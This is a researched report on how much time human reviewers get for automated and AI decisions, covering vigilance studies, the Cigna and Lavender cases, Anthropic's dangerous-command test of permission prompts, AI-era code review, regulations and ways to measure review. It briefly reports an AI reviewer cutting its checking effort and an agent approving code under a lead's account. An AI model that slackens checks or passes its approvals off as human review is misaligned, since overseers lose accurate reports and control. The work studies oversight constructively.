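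People who review the output of a good AI system are in a similar position, since nearly everything they see is correct. Suppose 100 of 10,000 AI decisions are wrong. If reviewers missed 7% of the errors in a test where half the decisions were wrong, their organisation would expect them to miss 7 of the 100. At the miss rate that Wolfe and colleagues found for rare targets, they would miss 30. Those percentages come from a simple search task and would differ for real decisions, but a test full of errors is still likely to make reviewers look better than they are at work. If the AI system becomes more accurate, fewer errors reach the reviewers, but they may catch a smaller share of them.

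Telling reviewers how many errors to expect may not change their behavior much. In the 2020 baggage experiment, Buser and colleagues told screeners how common prohibited items would be, but the screeners still needed about 20 minutes of screening to adjust fully. Over that time, they became more willing to stop bags if they saw many prohibited items and less willing if they saw few. Some of what looks like fatigue early in a session may therefore be reviewers learning how rare the targets are.

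Slowing people down does not seem to solve the problem either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues later tried, including forcing slower responses and having people search in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. These results are a reason to doubt that a minimum time per item is enough by itself, and one argument for adding seeded errors to the queue.

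Experiments with simulated security cameras had similar results. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* (2013) reports that participants missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and 25% when threats were more frequent.

### Breaks and session length

Breaks help in many laboratory vigilance tasks. In one version of the clock test that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. The evidence that breaks help is weaker for people who inspect images at their own pace. Besides the 2020 experiment with professional screeners, there is a study by Chavaillaz and colleagues that compared three break schedules in an hour of simulated baggage screening by novices. Detection was no different whether participants rested for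 10 minutes every 20 minutes, for 5 minutes every 20, or whenever they chose.

In breast screening, a break mainly changes how readily readers recall women. They recalled about 5% at the start of the working day and 4.7% just after a break of 20 minutes or more, and the rate then fell again as they continued. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers work through up to 200 cases without interruption if they wish, because this reduces needless recalls. That advice suits a service whose readers recall many healthy women. Where reviewers approve too readily, a break could help by making them more willing to stop items, though nobody appears to have tested this with reviewers of AI decisions.

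For baggage screening, Buser suggests considering sessions of 30 to 40 minutes instead of 20. The airport screeners put the best length at 32 minutes on average and said continuing became difficult after about 39. Because the steepest declines came at high workloads, a longer session is easier to justify if screeners can also slow down. For people who watch a live feed they cannot pause, Mackworth's limit of half an hour is still a reasonable precaution.

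These studies don't establish how many hours a day people should spend on review. Ghylin and colleagues compared four one-hour blocks of baggage screening in a laboratory, which is only half a working day. After the first hour, screeners caught fewer threats, but they also raised fewer false alarms and responded faster, with no loss of sensitivity. The cytology task force's limit of seven hours of screening a day may well be sensible, but these studies don't test it directly.

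## How long do people spend on automated decisions, and what do they catch?

People sometimes approve an automated decision within seconds, and in recent tests with AI coding agents they missed most of the errors researchers had planted. In the two best-known cases of very short review, people reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each denial at an American insurer and 20 seconds on each target for Israeli strikes in Gaza. Nobody has published what share of errors the reviewers caught in either case.

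### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In many US states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of conditions for which Cigna would pay for the procedure being claimed. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

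At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials took its doctors 100 hours to sign. Former employees said the doctors never saw the patients' records. If so, none of that time was spent on review, and giving the doctors a minute per claim would have achieved little unless Cigna had also shown them the records.

Cigna had previously paid many of these claims without reviewing them, because processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. PxDx made denials cheap, and when Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying.

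ProPublica did not establish how many denials were wrong. When one patient appealed the denial of a $350 blood test, a second Cigna doctor upheld it, but an outside reviewer later overturned it. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals would reveal few of the mistakes.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. In court it called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

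Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. According to Courthouse News, the judge dismissed the claims for wrongful denial of benefits but allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members. He objected to a reading of the plan under which a medical director merely "pushes the button". At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what the doctors did.

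The two sides in the case were still gathering evidence in August 2026. One *Joint Stipulation* (2026), an agreement between them, removed one of the three plaintiffs. In another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), they reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that its witnesses would testify once for this case and a similar one in Connecticut.

Cigna's doctors also had time targets for cases they did examine. A later ProPublica report, republished by the doctors' group PNHP, describes dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for approving an expensive treatment in advance and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do a good job in four minutes.

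### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* says officers admitted spending only 20 seconds before authorising a strike, although they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Many checked only that the target was a man.

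Checking that a target was male would reveal an error if Lavender had marked a woman, but it could not distinguish a militant from any other man. An officer who checked nothing else spent no time on the most important question, whether the target was a militant. Fortune (2024) reports that Lavender's list reached as many as 37,000 people. If a tenth of them were wrongly marked, that would be 3,700 people.

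The Israeli army rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The army did not say in its reply how long those examinations take.

The officers are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts, so the 20-second figure remains an allegation. Even if it is right, lack of time may not be the main problem. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests a mix of pressure to approve many targets, fatigue, and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's answer). The officers also told +972 that the army had loosened its criteria for targets and allowed more civilian deaths per strike. An officer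 with more time would still have applied those looser rules.

### Permission prompts from AI agents

Anthropic's AI coding agent, Claude Code, writes code, runs commands and changes files on a developer's computer. For a long time, it asked users by default to approve such actions, which led to what Anthropic calls "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people check them. Anthropic therefore also tested how people respond to a dangerous command.

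A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

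Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of all prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands at a similar rate, they could hardly tell dangerous commands from safe ones by the end of a long session. Anthropic did not publish how often the testers rejected harmless commands. It also did not say whether the vendor placed the dangerous command at random, so some of the decline may come from differences between the testers who reached 50 prompts and the rest.

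The catch rate of 13.6% calls for caution because Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with its own classifier, and the testers had no code or data of their own to lose. But even several times that rate would be poor for a safeguard. The study can't show whether more time would have helped, because Anthropic didn't report how long people looked at each prompt.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Users seem to pay more attention to plans. They reject 39% of those Claude presents for approval, though some of these rejections must be changes of mind rather than caught errors. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise did little monitoring while agents worked, but they set limits beforehand,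 planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result. The seconds spent on a prompt therefore understate the total time a developer spends on oversight.

### Code review after output doubled

A production target can overload reviewers even if it applies only to the people whose work they review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it.

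| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The company's number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but its number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total also tripled, the number of unreviewed pull requests rose about ninefold.

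An approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong. He and colleagues did not measure reading time, so they could not tell how many of these approvals were rubber stamps.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, known as reverts, did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, as He and colleagues argue, but reverts are a weak measure of what reviewers miss. A missed error leads to a revert only if someone later discovers it and then undoes the change instead of repairing it. With e for the error rate and c for the catch rate, the share of changes that developers later revert because of errors is roughly

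e × (1 − c) × d × r,

where d is the share of missed errors that someone discovers and r is the share of those that developers fix by reverting. Suppose 4% of changes contain an error, reviewers catch 60% of them, developers discover half of the rest and they revert a quarter of those. They then revert 0.2% of changes. If the catch rate falls to 40%, half as many errors again get through. But if fewer people now know the code and they discover only a third of the missed errors, the revert rate is still 0.2%.

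Developers may also be repairing faulty changes more often, since AI makes repairs quick to write. According to estimates by He and colleagues, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold at the April 2026 level of AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the fixes were for old or new defects. However, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code.

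Open-source projects show a less uniform change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting the results by contributor. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. Reviewers approved jointly written pull requests from developers with little ownership of the code faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the opposite of the pattern for work written without AI.

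### Time limits on judging AI advice

None of these cases isolates the effect of time, because nobody assigned the time per decision at random. Some older experiments did limit how long people had to judge AI advice. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) gave participants between 10 and 25 seconds to predict how a student would do, with an AI model's prediction in view. Participants with more time disagreed more often with predictions that were wrong. In a second experiment, participants got extra time when the model was less confident. The extra time, combined with an explanation, improved decisions when the model was both unsure and wrong.

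*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop et al., 2024) used logic puzzles and found that time pressure changed which kinds of AI help were most useful. People who tended to over-rely on AI used that help differently from other participants, so an average over everyone can hide a group that accepts nearly everything. The newer pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions*, found only a modest increase in reliance under time pressure, and the luggage-screening experiment found no increase.

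Participants in these experiments judged one piece of advice at a time, with the relevant information in front of them. Someone who reviews an agent's work must also decide what to check.

### Checks that cannot expose the error

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people and found that their generic checks missed silent defects. Each participant had an AI agent write six short Python functions. Two were correct, two had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and two had a silent defect that those tests didn't catch. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

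Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a recorded outcome (39%). After 79% of their failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Nearly all of them had done some checking beyond the supplied tests, but most of the checks could not have revealed the defect:

| What happened to the 43 defects that participants did not fix | Number |
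|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied tests | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. The participant could rerun the supplied example or test a cancelled charge any number of times without finding the error. A single test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

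Participants moved on when they were satisfied, so those who missed a defect had chosen to stop, and more time alone would not have been enough. In terms of the speed–accuracy curve, accuracy on this kind of error stays close to zero however long a generic check takes.

Time still mattered somewhat. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They spent some of the extra five minutes repairing the code after finding the defect, so the difference overstates how much longer they searched. Skill probably mattered too. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups are small.

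After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They were no more likely to go beyond the supplied tests, and their confidence hardly changed, but they recognised defects more often and more of their checks seemed to address what the task required. Everyone received this feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

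## What do laws and regulators say about reviewers' time?

Most laws on AI-assisted decisions require a reviewer who understands the system and has the authority to overrule it, but let the organisation decide how long that reviewer gets. Under Colorado's new rules, an employer or lender may also have to show that its reviewer had enough time, but the rules don't specify a number of seconds or items. Older rules for human inspectors are more specific.

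### Four kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on items | US limit of 100 cervical slides per person per day | Whether the reviewer uses the time |
| Required rest | EU limit of about 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening at airports, then at least 10 minutes without images | How fast the screener works in those 20 minutes |
| Ban on quotas | US ban on production quotas based on tax enforcement results | How many cases each official gets |
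| Duty to provide enough review, without a number | EU duty on digital labour platforms to provide "sufficient human resources" for oversight | What counts as enough |

Only the cap guarantees a minimum average time per item. The airport rule applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow, and it does not limit how many images a screener may inspect per minute.

Section 1204 of the Internal Revenue Service Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998 bars the US tax agency from using records of enforcement results to evaluate employees, or to impose or suggest production quotas or goals. The ban mainly addresses bias, because an official whose manager counts the tax they recover has a reason to decide against the taxpayer, however much time they have. It does not stop managers from giving officials too many cases.

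The duty on labour platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing companies, to oversee automated decisions about workers comes from the EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. In the capacity condition, V × L ≤ C, the directive requires enough reviewer capacity (C) but does not set the time each item needs (L). A platform that assumes ten seconds per decision can therefore claim to comply while using a sixtieth of the reviewers it would need at ten minutes.

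### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers systems that "materially influence" decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), organisations must tell people when they use such a system. After an adverse decision, they must explain the system's role within 30 days, and the person affected may ask for human review.

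An organisation can avoid these duties if the AI output played only a minor part in the decision, so it has a reason to claim that a person really decided. On 19 November 2026, the state's Attorney General adopted rules that require the organisation to support this claim with evidence. According to the adopted text, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the rules presume that an AI system's score, rank or recommendation about someone materially influenced the outcome if the organisation reviewed it before or during the decision.

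The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the AI output;
- "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so;
- had the authority to conduct that review;
- had enough expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the decision went against the AI output also counts.

In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager just hires the top name on a ranked list.

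The reviewer's time was a late addition to Colorado's rules. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible standards for when an AI output falls outside the Act, and neither mentioned the reviewer's time. Under the first, an output fell outside the Act only if its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental. Under the second, it could fall outside if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, judged the second standard easier for businesses to meet, and the department chose that one in October.

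In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the October draft confused correlation with causation. The draft presumed that an output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had seen the output and the decision was consistent with it, so a trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer would trigger the presumption. Crenshaw is right that agreement alone does not prove rubber-stamping. The adopted presumption, as Staney quotes it, depends on whether the organisation reviewed the output, so it no longer singles out agreement but covers more decisions.

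The presumption resembles a safety analysis that doesn't count human review as a safeguard until someone shows that it works. Colorado's test, however, is whether the person judged independently of the AI output, which a reviewer can do and still miss errors. An employer could therefore rebut the presumption without knowing what share of errors its reviewers catch.

The phrase "reasonably necessary" at least ties the time to the task. Suppose a recruiter has four hours for 300 scored applications, or 48 seconds each. The employer would have to explain how the recruiter could independently review substantial information about each candidate in that time. Many employers would struggle to produce evidence for this. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, writes that the speed of recruiters' decisions was tracked, but never how they were made.

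### Human review after a rejection

A second set of Colorado rules applies when someone asks for human review of an adverse decision. The organisation must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI may not assist in the review. These deadlines limit how long the applicant waits but do not guarantee the reviewer any amount of time to work on the case.

Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who did not make the original decision and does not report to the person who did. The reviewer also needed training, knowledge of the subject, and protection from retaliation and from steering by upper management. The draft set no minimum review time, but it required organisations to keep "review timestamps" and a written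 justification for each decision.

Timestamps could expose a review that lasted two seconds, but they cannot show whether a reviewer who had a file open for ten minutes read it. Under the draft, a full reversal of the original decision was also a sign that the review was meaningful. This is weak evidence, because a careless reviewer can reverse a correct decision that a careful one would uphold.

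Organisations have to offer this review only where it is commercially reasonable. Under the August draft, this standard depended partly on their size and capacity, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified reviewers, so a shortage of reviewers could justify offering less review. But the draft presumed that review was reasonable when the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, such as housing.

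### Whether Colorado can enforce its rules

The rules are due to take effect with the Act on 1 January 2027, although Staney noted on 3 December that they had been adopted but were not yet final. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, which creates no new right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, before enforcing the Act, the Attorney General must give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation if correction is possible.

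A lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, over Colorado's earlier AI law has also put enforcement on hold. In April 2026, xAI, the US Justice Department and Colorado's Attorney General jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines in the case. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the resulting order protects companies from penalties and investigation for alleged violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order of the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) extends to laws that replace the earlier one, so it covers the new Act.

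xAI must file its request within 28 days of the rules' final adoption. If 19 November counts as that date, the deadline is 17 December. Even a ruling on that day would extend the protection to 31 December, so it will very probably last into 2027. Giving recruiters too little time does not in itself break the rules, but it can leave an employer unable to rebut the presumption, so that the Act's duties to applicants apply. If the employer ignored those duties in early January, it would not risk a penalty.

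Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* reports that, according to the joint request, the Attorney General did not intend to enforce the law until the rulemaking had ended. In October his department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapted. Crenshaw complained that this statement does not bind the department or define those violations. Because few cases are likely at first, it could take years to establish what "time reasonably necessary" means.

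### The EU, the UK and the Netherlands

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation;
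- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not mention the time available for each decision. A regulator could argue that it implies a duty to allow enough time, because nobody can interpret a complex output correctly in five seconds. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and "support". Support could include time, but the Act does not define it that way.

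These duties were to apply from August 2026. Amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

European data protection law restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means, which gives organisations a reason to claim that a person was involved. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. As in Colorado, a person's final sign-off does not necessarily exempt a decision from the rules.

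In non-binding guidance from September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor judges human involvement by its effect on outcomes. An organisation can test that effect by measuring its reviewers' catch rate and false rejection rate. Logging the minutes they spend on review would not be enough.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advises that reviewers should weigh the AI recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have the authority to reject it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

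The Dutch data protection authority addresses time more directly, naming time pressure, lack of knowledge and unclear interfaces in its 2025 work on meaningful human intervention as factors that can affect a reviewer's decision. It did not set a minimum review time, but an organisation that follows its advice would need to examine its quotas as well as its training.

### Does any rule for AI review set a number?

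None of these general rules sets a minimum number of seconds per AI decision or a maximum number of decisions per day. California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, do not appear to set either limit. Their test for human involvement, as described in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

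The AI Act sets a minimum number of reviewers only for high-risk systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. The rule doesn't set a minimum time for each check.

Cervical screening is the exception, since the federal slide cap limits a screener to 200 AI-assisted cases a day. But Congress and the regulators created the cap for screeners using microscopes, and they didn't base it on how many AI errors screeners catch at that pace.

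### The case for and against a number

A minimum time per item is easier to enforce than a general duty to give reviewers enough time. An inspector can divide the hours worked by the items completed, whereas proving that a reviewer lacked the time "reasonably necessary" may require evidence about each kind of case. Reviewers could also cite a legal minimum when their employer raises the quota. Even a very low minimum would rule out the 1.2 seconds per denial reported at Cigna. Colorado's Act expressly allowed the Attorney General to use "objective indicators" when defining material influence, so he could have considered a minimum time.

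The main objection to a single minimum review time is that some items take longer to review than others. In one example from Colorado's August draft, a tenant loses a lease renewal because the AI system counted rental violations that the tenant had been cleared of. The reviewer must examine the tenant's new evidence. In another, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the system worked properly and that the credit score was below the threshold. A single minimum would be too short for the first case or longer than necessary for the second.

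A minimum review time also encourages reviewers to wait until it passes instead of reviewing. If the software disables the "approve" button for 30 seconds, a reviewer under a quota can look at something else until the button unlocks. The log would show full compliance, as it would for the moderator in Bogotá who covered her screen for ten seconds.

A low legal minimum time is still useful for decisions that cannot be made properly in a few seconds, as long as regulators do not accept it as proof of adequate review. Above that minimum, the law could require each organisation to set its own time for each type of item and justify it with measured catch rates. The cervical screening rules already require personal limits of this kind. Laboratories reportedly set nearly all of these limits at the legal maximum, so inspectors would have to examine the measurements behind each limit as well as the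 daily totals.

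## How can the effective review time per AI decision be measured?

An organisation can estimate effective review time by logging when a reviewer opens and decides each item, then subtracting any time in which the reviewer could not have found an error. The result is an upper limit, because the reviewer may not have been paying attention for all of the remaining time. To find out how well reviewers detect errors in that time, the organisation has to plant known errors and count how many they catch.

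### From the shift to the seconds that count

Measuring review time first requires a log that shows whether a person made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examined 263 code changes at a start-up that required approval from someone other than the author. For 71 of them, the only approval came from an AI agent using the technical lead's account, and the platform recorded it as the lead's own. Giving agents separate accounts would make such approvals visible, but a person may still pass on an agent's verdict without reading anything.

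Review time should be measured from when the item opens on the reviewer's screen, not from when it joins the queue. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yet they wrote about a fifth fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth, so the extra hours were probably spent waiting in a queue.

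Meta (2022) tracks "Time In Review", which covers waiting, separately from "Eyeball Time", which covers looking and should fall if engineers start rubber-stamping. The two measures can change independently. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 12,500 authors of code changes, in which the researchers assigned a named reviewer to changes that had been sent only to a team. Time under review fell by 11.6%, with no sign that reviewers spent less time looking.

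The next steps remove time from the log:

1. **Idle time.** Software can stop the clock after a period without typing, clicking or scrolling. A short cut-off deletes real reading, since people often sit still over a dense page, while a long one counts coffee breaks. It is worth calculating the results with cut-offs of 30, 60 and 120 seconds to see whether the choice matters.
2. **Parallel windows.** Only the window in front should count, and no second should count towards two items.
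3. **Bulk approvals.** Items that a reviewer approved in a batch without opening them get no review time.
4. **Handling and data entry.** These took 91 of the 144 seconds available per slide in the cytology task force's calculation. Timing each step for a sample of items gives an amount to subtract.
5. **Reviews without the evidence.** If the reviewer never opened the material that could expose an error, the effective review time for that error is zero.

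The following figures are invented, for a reviewer who makes 400 decisions in eight hours and approves 120 of them in bulk:

| | Minutes removed | Minutes left | Average per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole shift | – | 480 | 72.0 s |
| No item open | 90 | 390 | 58.5 s |
| Idle time and other windows | 80 | 310 | 46.5 s |
| Handling and data entry | 95 | 215 | 32.3 s |
| Reviews in which the evidence stayed closed | 25 | 190 | 28.5 s |

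The reviewer opened the evidence for 210 items and spent an average of 54 seconds on each. The other 190 got no effective review.

To apply the last step, the organisation needs a list of the errors that matter and the material that would reveal each one. A wrong income figure in a benefit decision, for example, might be visible only in the applicant's payslip. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Lijo attributes this increase entirely to reduced effort. People can also miss an error with the evidence in front of them, like the programmers who produced proof of a defect but didn't recognise it. A reviewer who never opened a file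 can't have competently checked for errors that only that file could reveal, though opening it doesn't prove that the review was competent.

### What each kind of log can show

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival and decision times | How long the item took to get through the queue | How long anyone looked at it |
| Opening and decision times | The longest the review can have lasted | Whether the reviewer was at the desk |
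| Time on each page | Which parts were on the screen, and for how long | Whether the reviewer read them |
| Files opened | Which errors the reviewer had no chance of finding | Whether the reviewer understood the files |
| Eye tracking | Where the reviewer looked, and for how long | What the reviewer noticed |

Measuring time per page works best when the evidence has its own page. If everything is on one long screen, the log cannot show whether the reviewer spent a minute on the payslip or on the AI's summary.

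Eye tracking can make that distinction. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes its use to study how, when and why baggage screeners make errors. It can separate errors that reviewers never looked at from errors they looked at but didn't recognise. More time may help with the first kind, and training with the second. But a person can look at the right line while thinking about something else. Permanent eye tracking would also be intrusive, so a short study with volunteers makes more sense. It could show how much of their time on a page reviewers spend looking at the evidence, though volunteers may read more carefully than usual because they know they are being tracked.

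### Why the mean misleads

On the invented curve from earlier, a reviewer catches nothing in the first 20 seconds. If every item gets 52.4 seconds, the catch rate is 50%. If half the items get 10 seconds and the other half get 94.8, the mean is still 52.4 seconds, but the catch rate is only about 38%. The reviewer catches nothing in the rushed half, and the extra time on the other half raises its catch rate only from 50% to 76%.

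The mean can also make review look worse than it is. In the invented shift, the average of 28.5 seconds corresponds to a catch rate of 17%. If the reviewer in fact spent 54 seconds on each of 210 items and none on the rest, the catch rate is about 27%. The calculation should therefore apply the curve to each item and average the results:

average catch rate = (1/N) × Σ c(tᵢ),

where N is the number of items and tᵢ is the effective review time of item i. This assumes that errors are equally common among items that get little time and items that get a lot. Reviewers who rush only the safer items do better than the formula predicts.

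For each type of item, a useful report would give the share with no effective review, the median effective review time, and the time spent on the fastest tenth and quarter. The fastest reviews matter more for missed errors, whereas Meta concentrates on the slowest quarter of its waiting times because those delays annoy engineers. The length of the item also matters, since ten seconds may be enough to review a two-line change but not a thousand lines. According to Rigby and colleagues, one commercial code-review tool has recorded viewing time since 2006 to identify people who looked too briefly for the size of the change.

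### Seeded items

Airports have the most experience with seeded items. Their system, threat image projection, adds pictures of weapons to the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the image again without the projection. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

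*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners who found more projected threats also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projections had roughly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projections. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners with each other, or with themselves over time, than for estimating how many real threats get through.

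**How many are needed.** For n seeded errors and a catch rate c, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n).

| Seeded errors | 95% confidence interval around a catch rate of 50% |
|---|---|
| 25 | 30% to 70% |
| 50 | 36% to 64% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% |

About 100 seeded decisions are enough for a rough estimate. A reviewer who makes 400 decisions a day, 2% of them seeded, would reach that number in 13 working days.

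Judging individual reviewers takes many seeded errors. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. Screeners needed an average of 125 projections for a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for a first indication. They needed 214 for 0.8, the recommended minimum when a score has consequences for someone, and 481 for 0.9. These numbers rose over the four years as scores approached the maximum and screeners became harder to tell apart. Seeded errors that nearly everyone catches therefore take up reviewers' time but do little to distinguish between reviewers.

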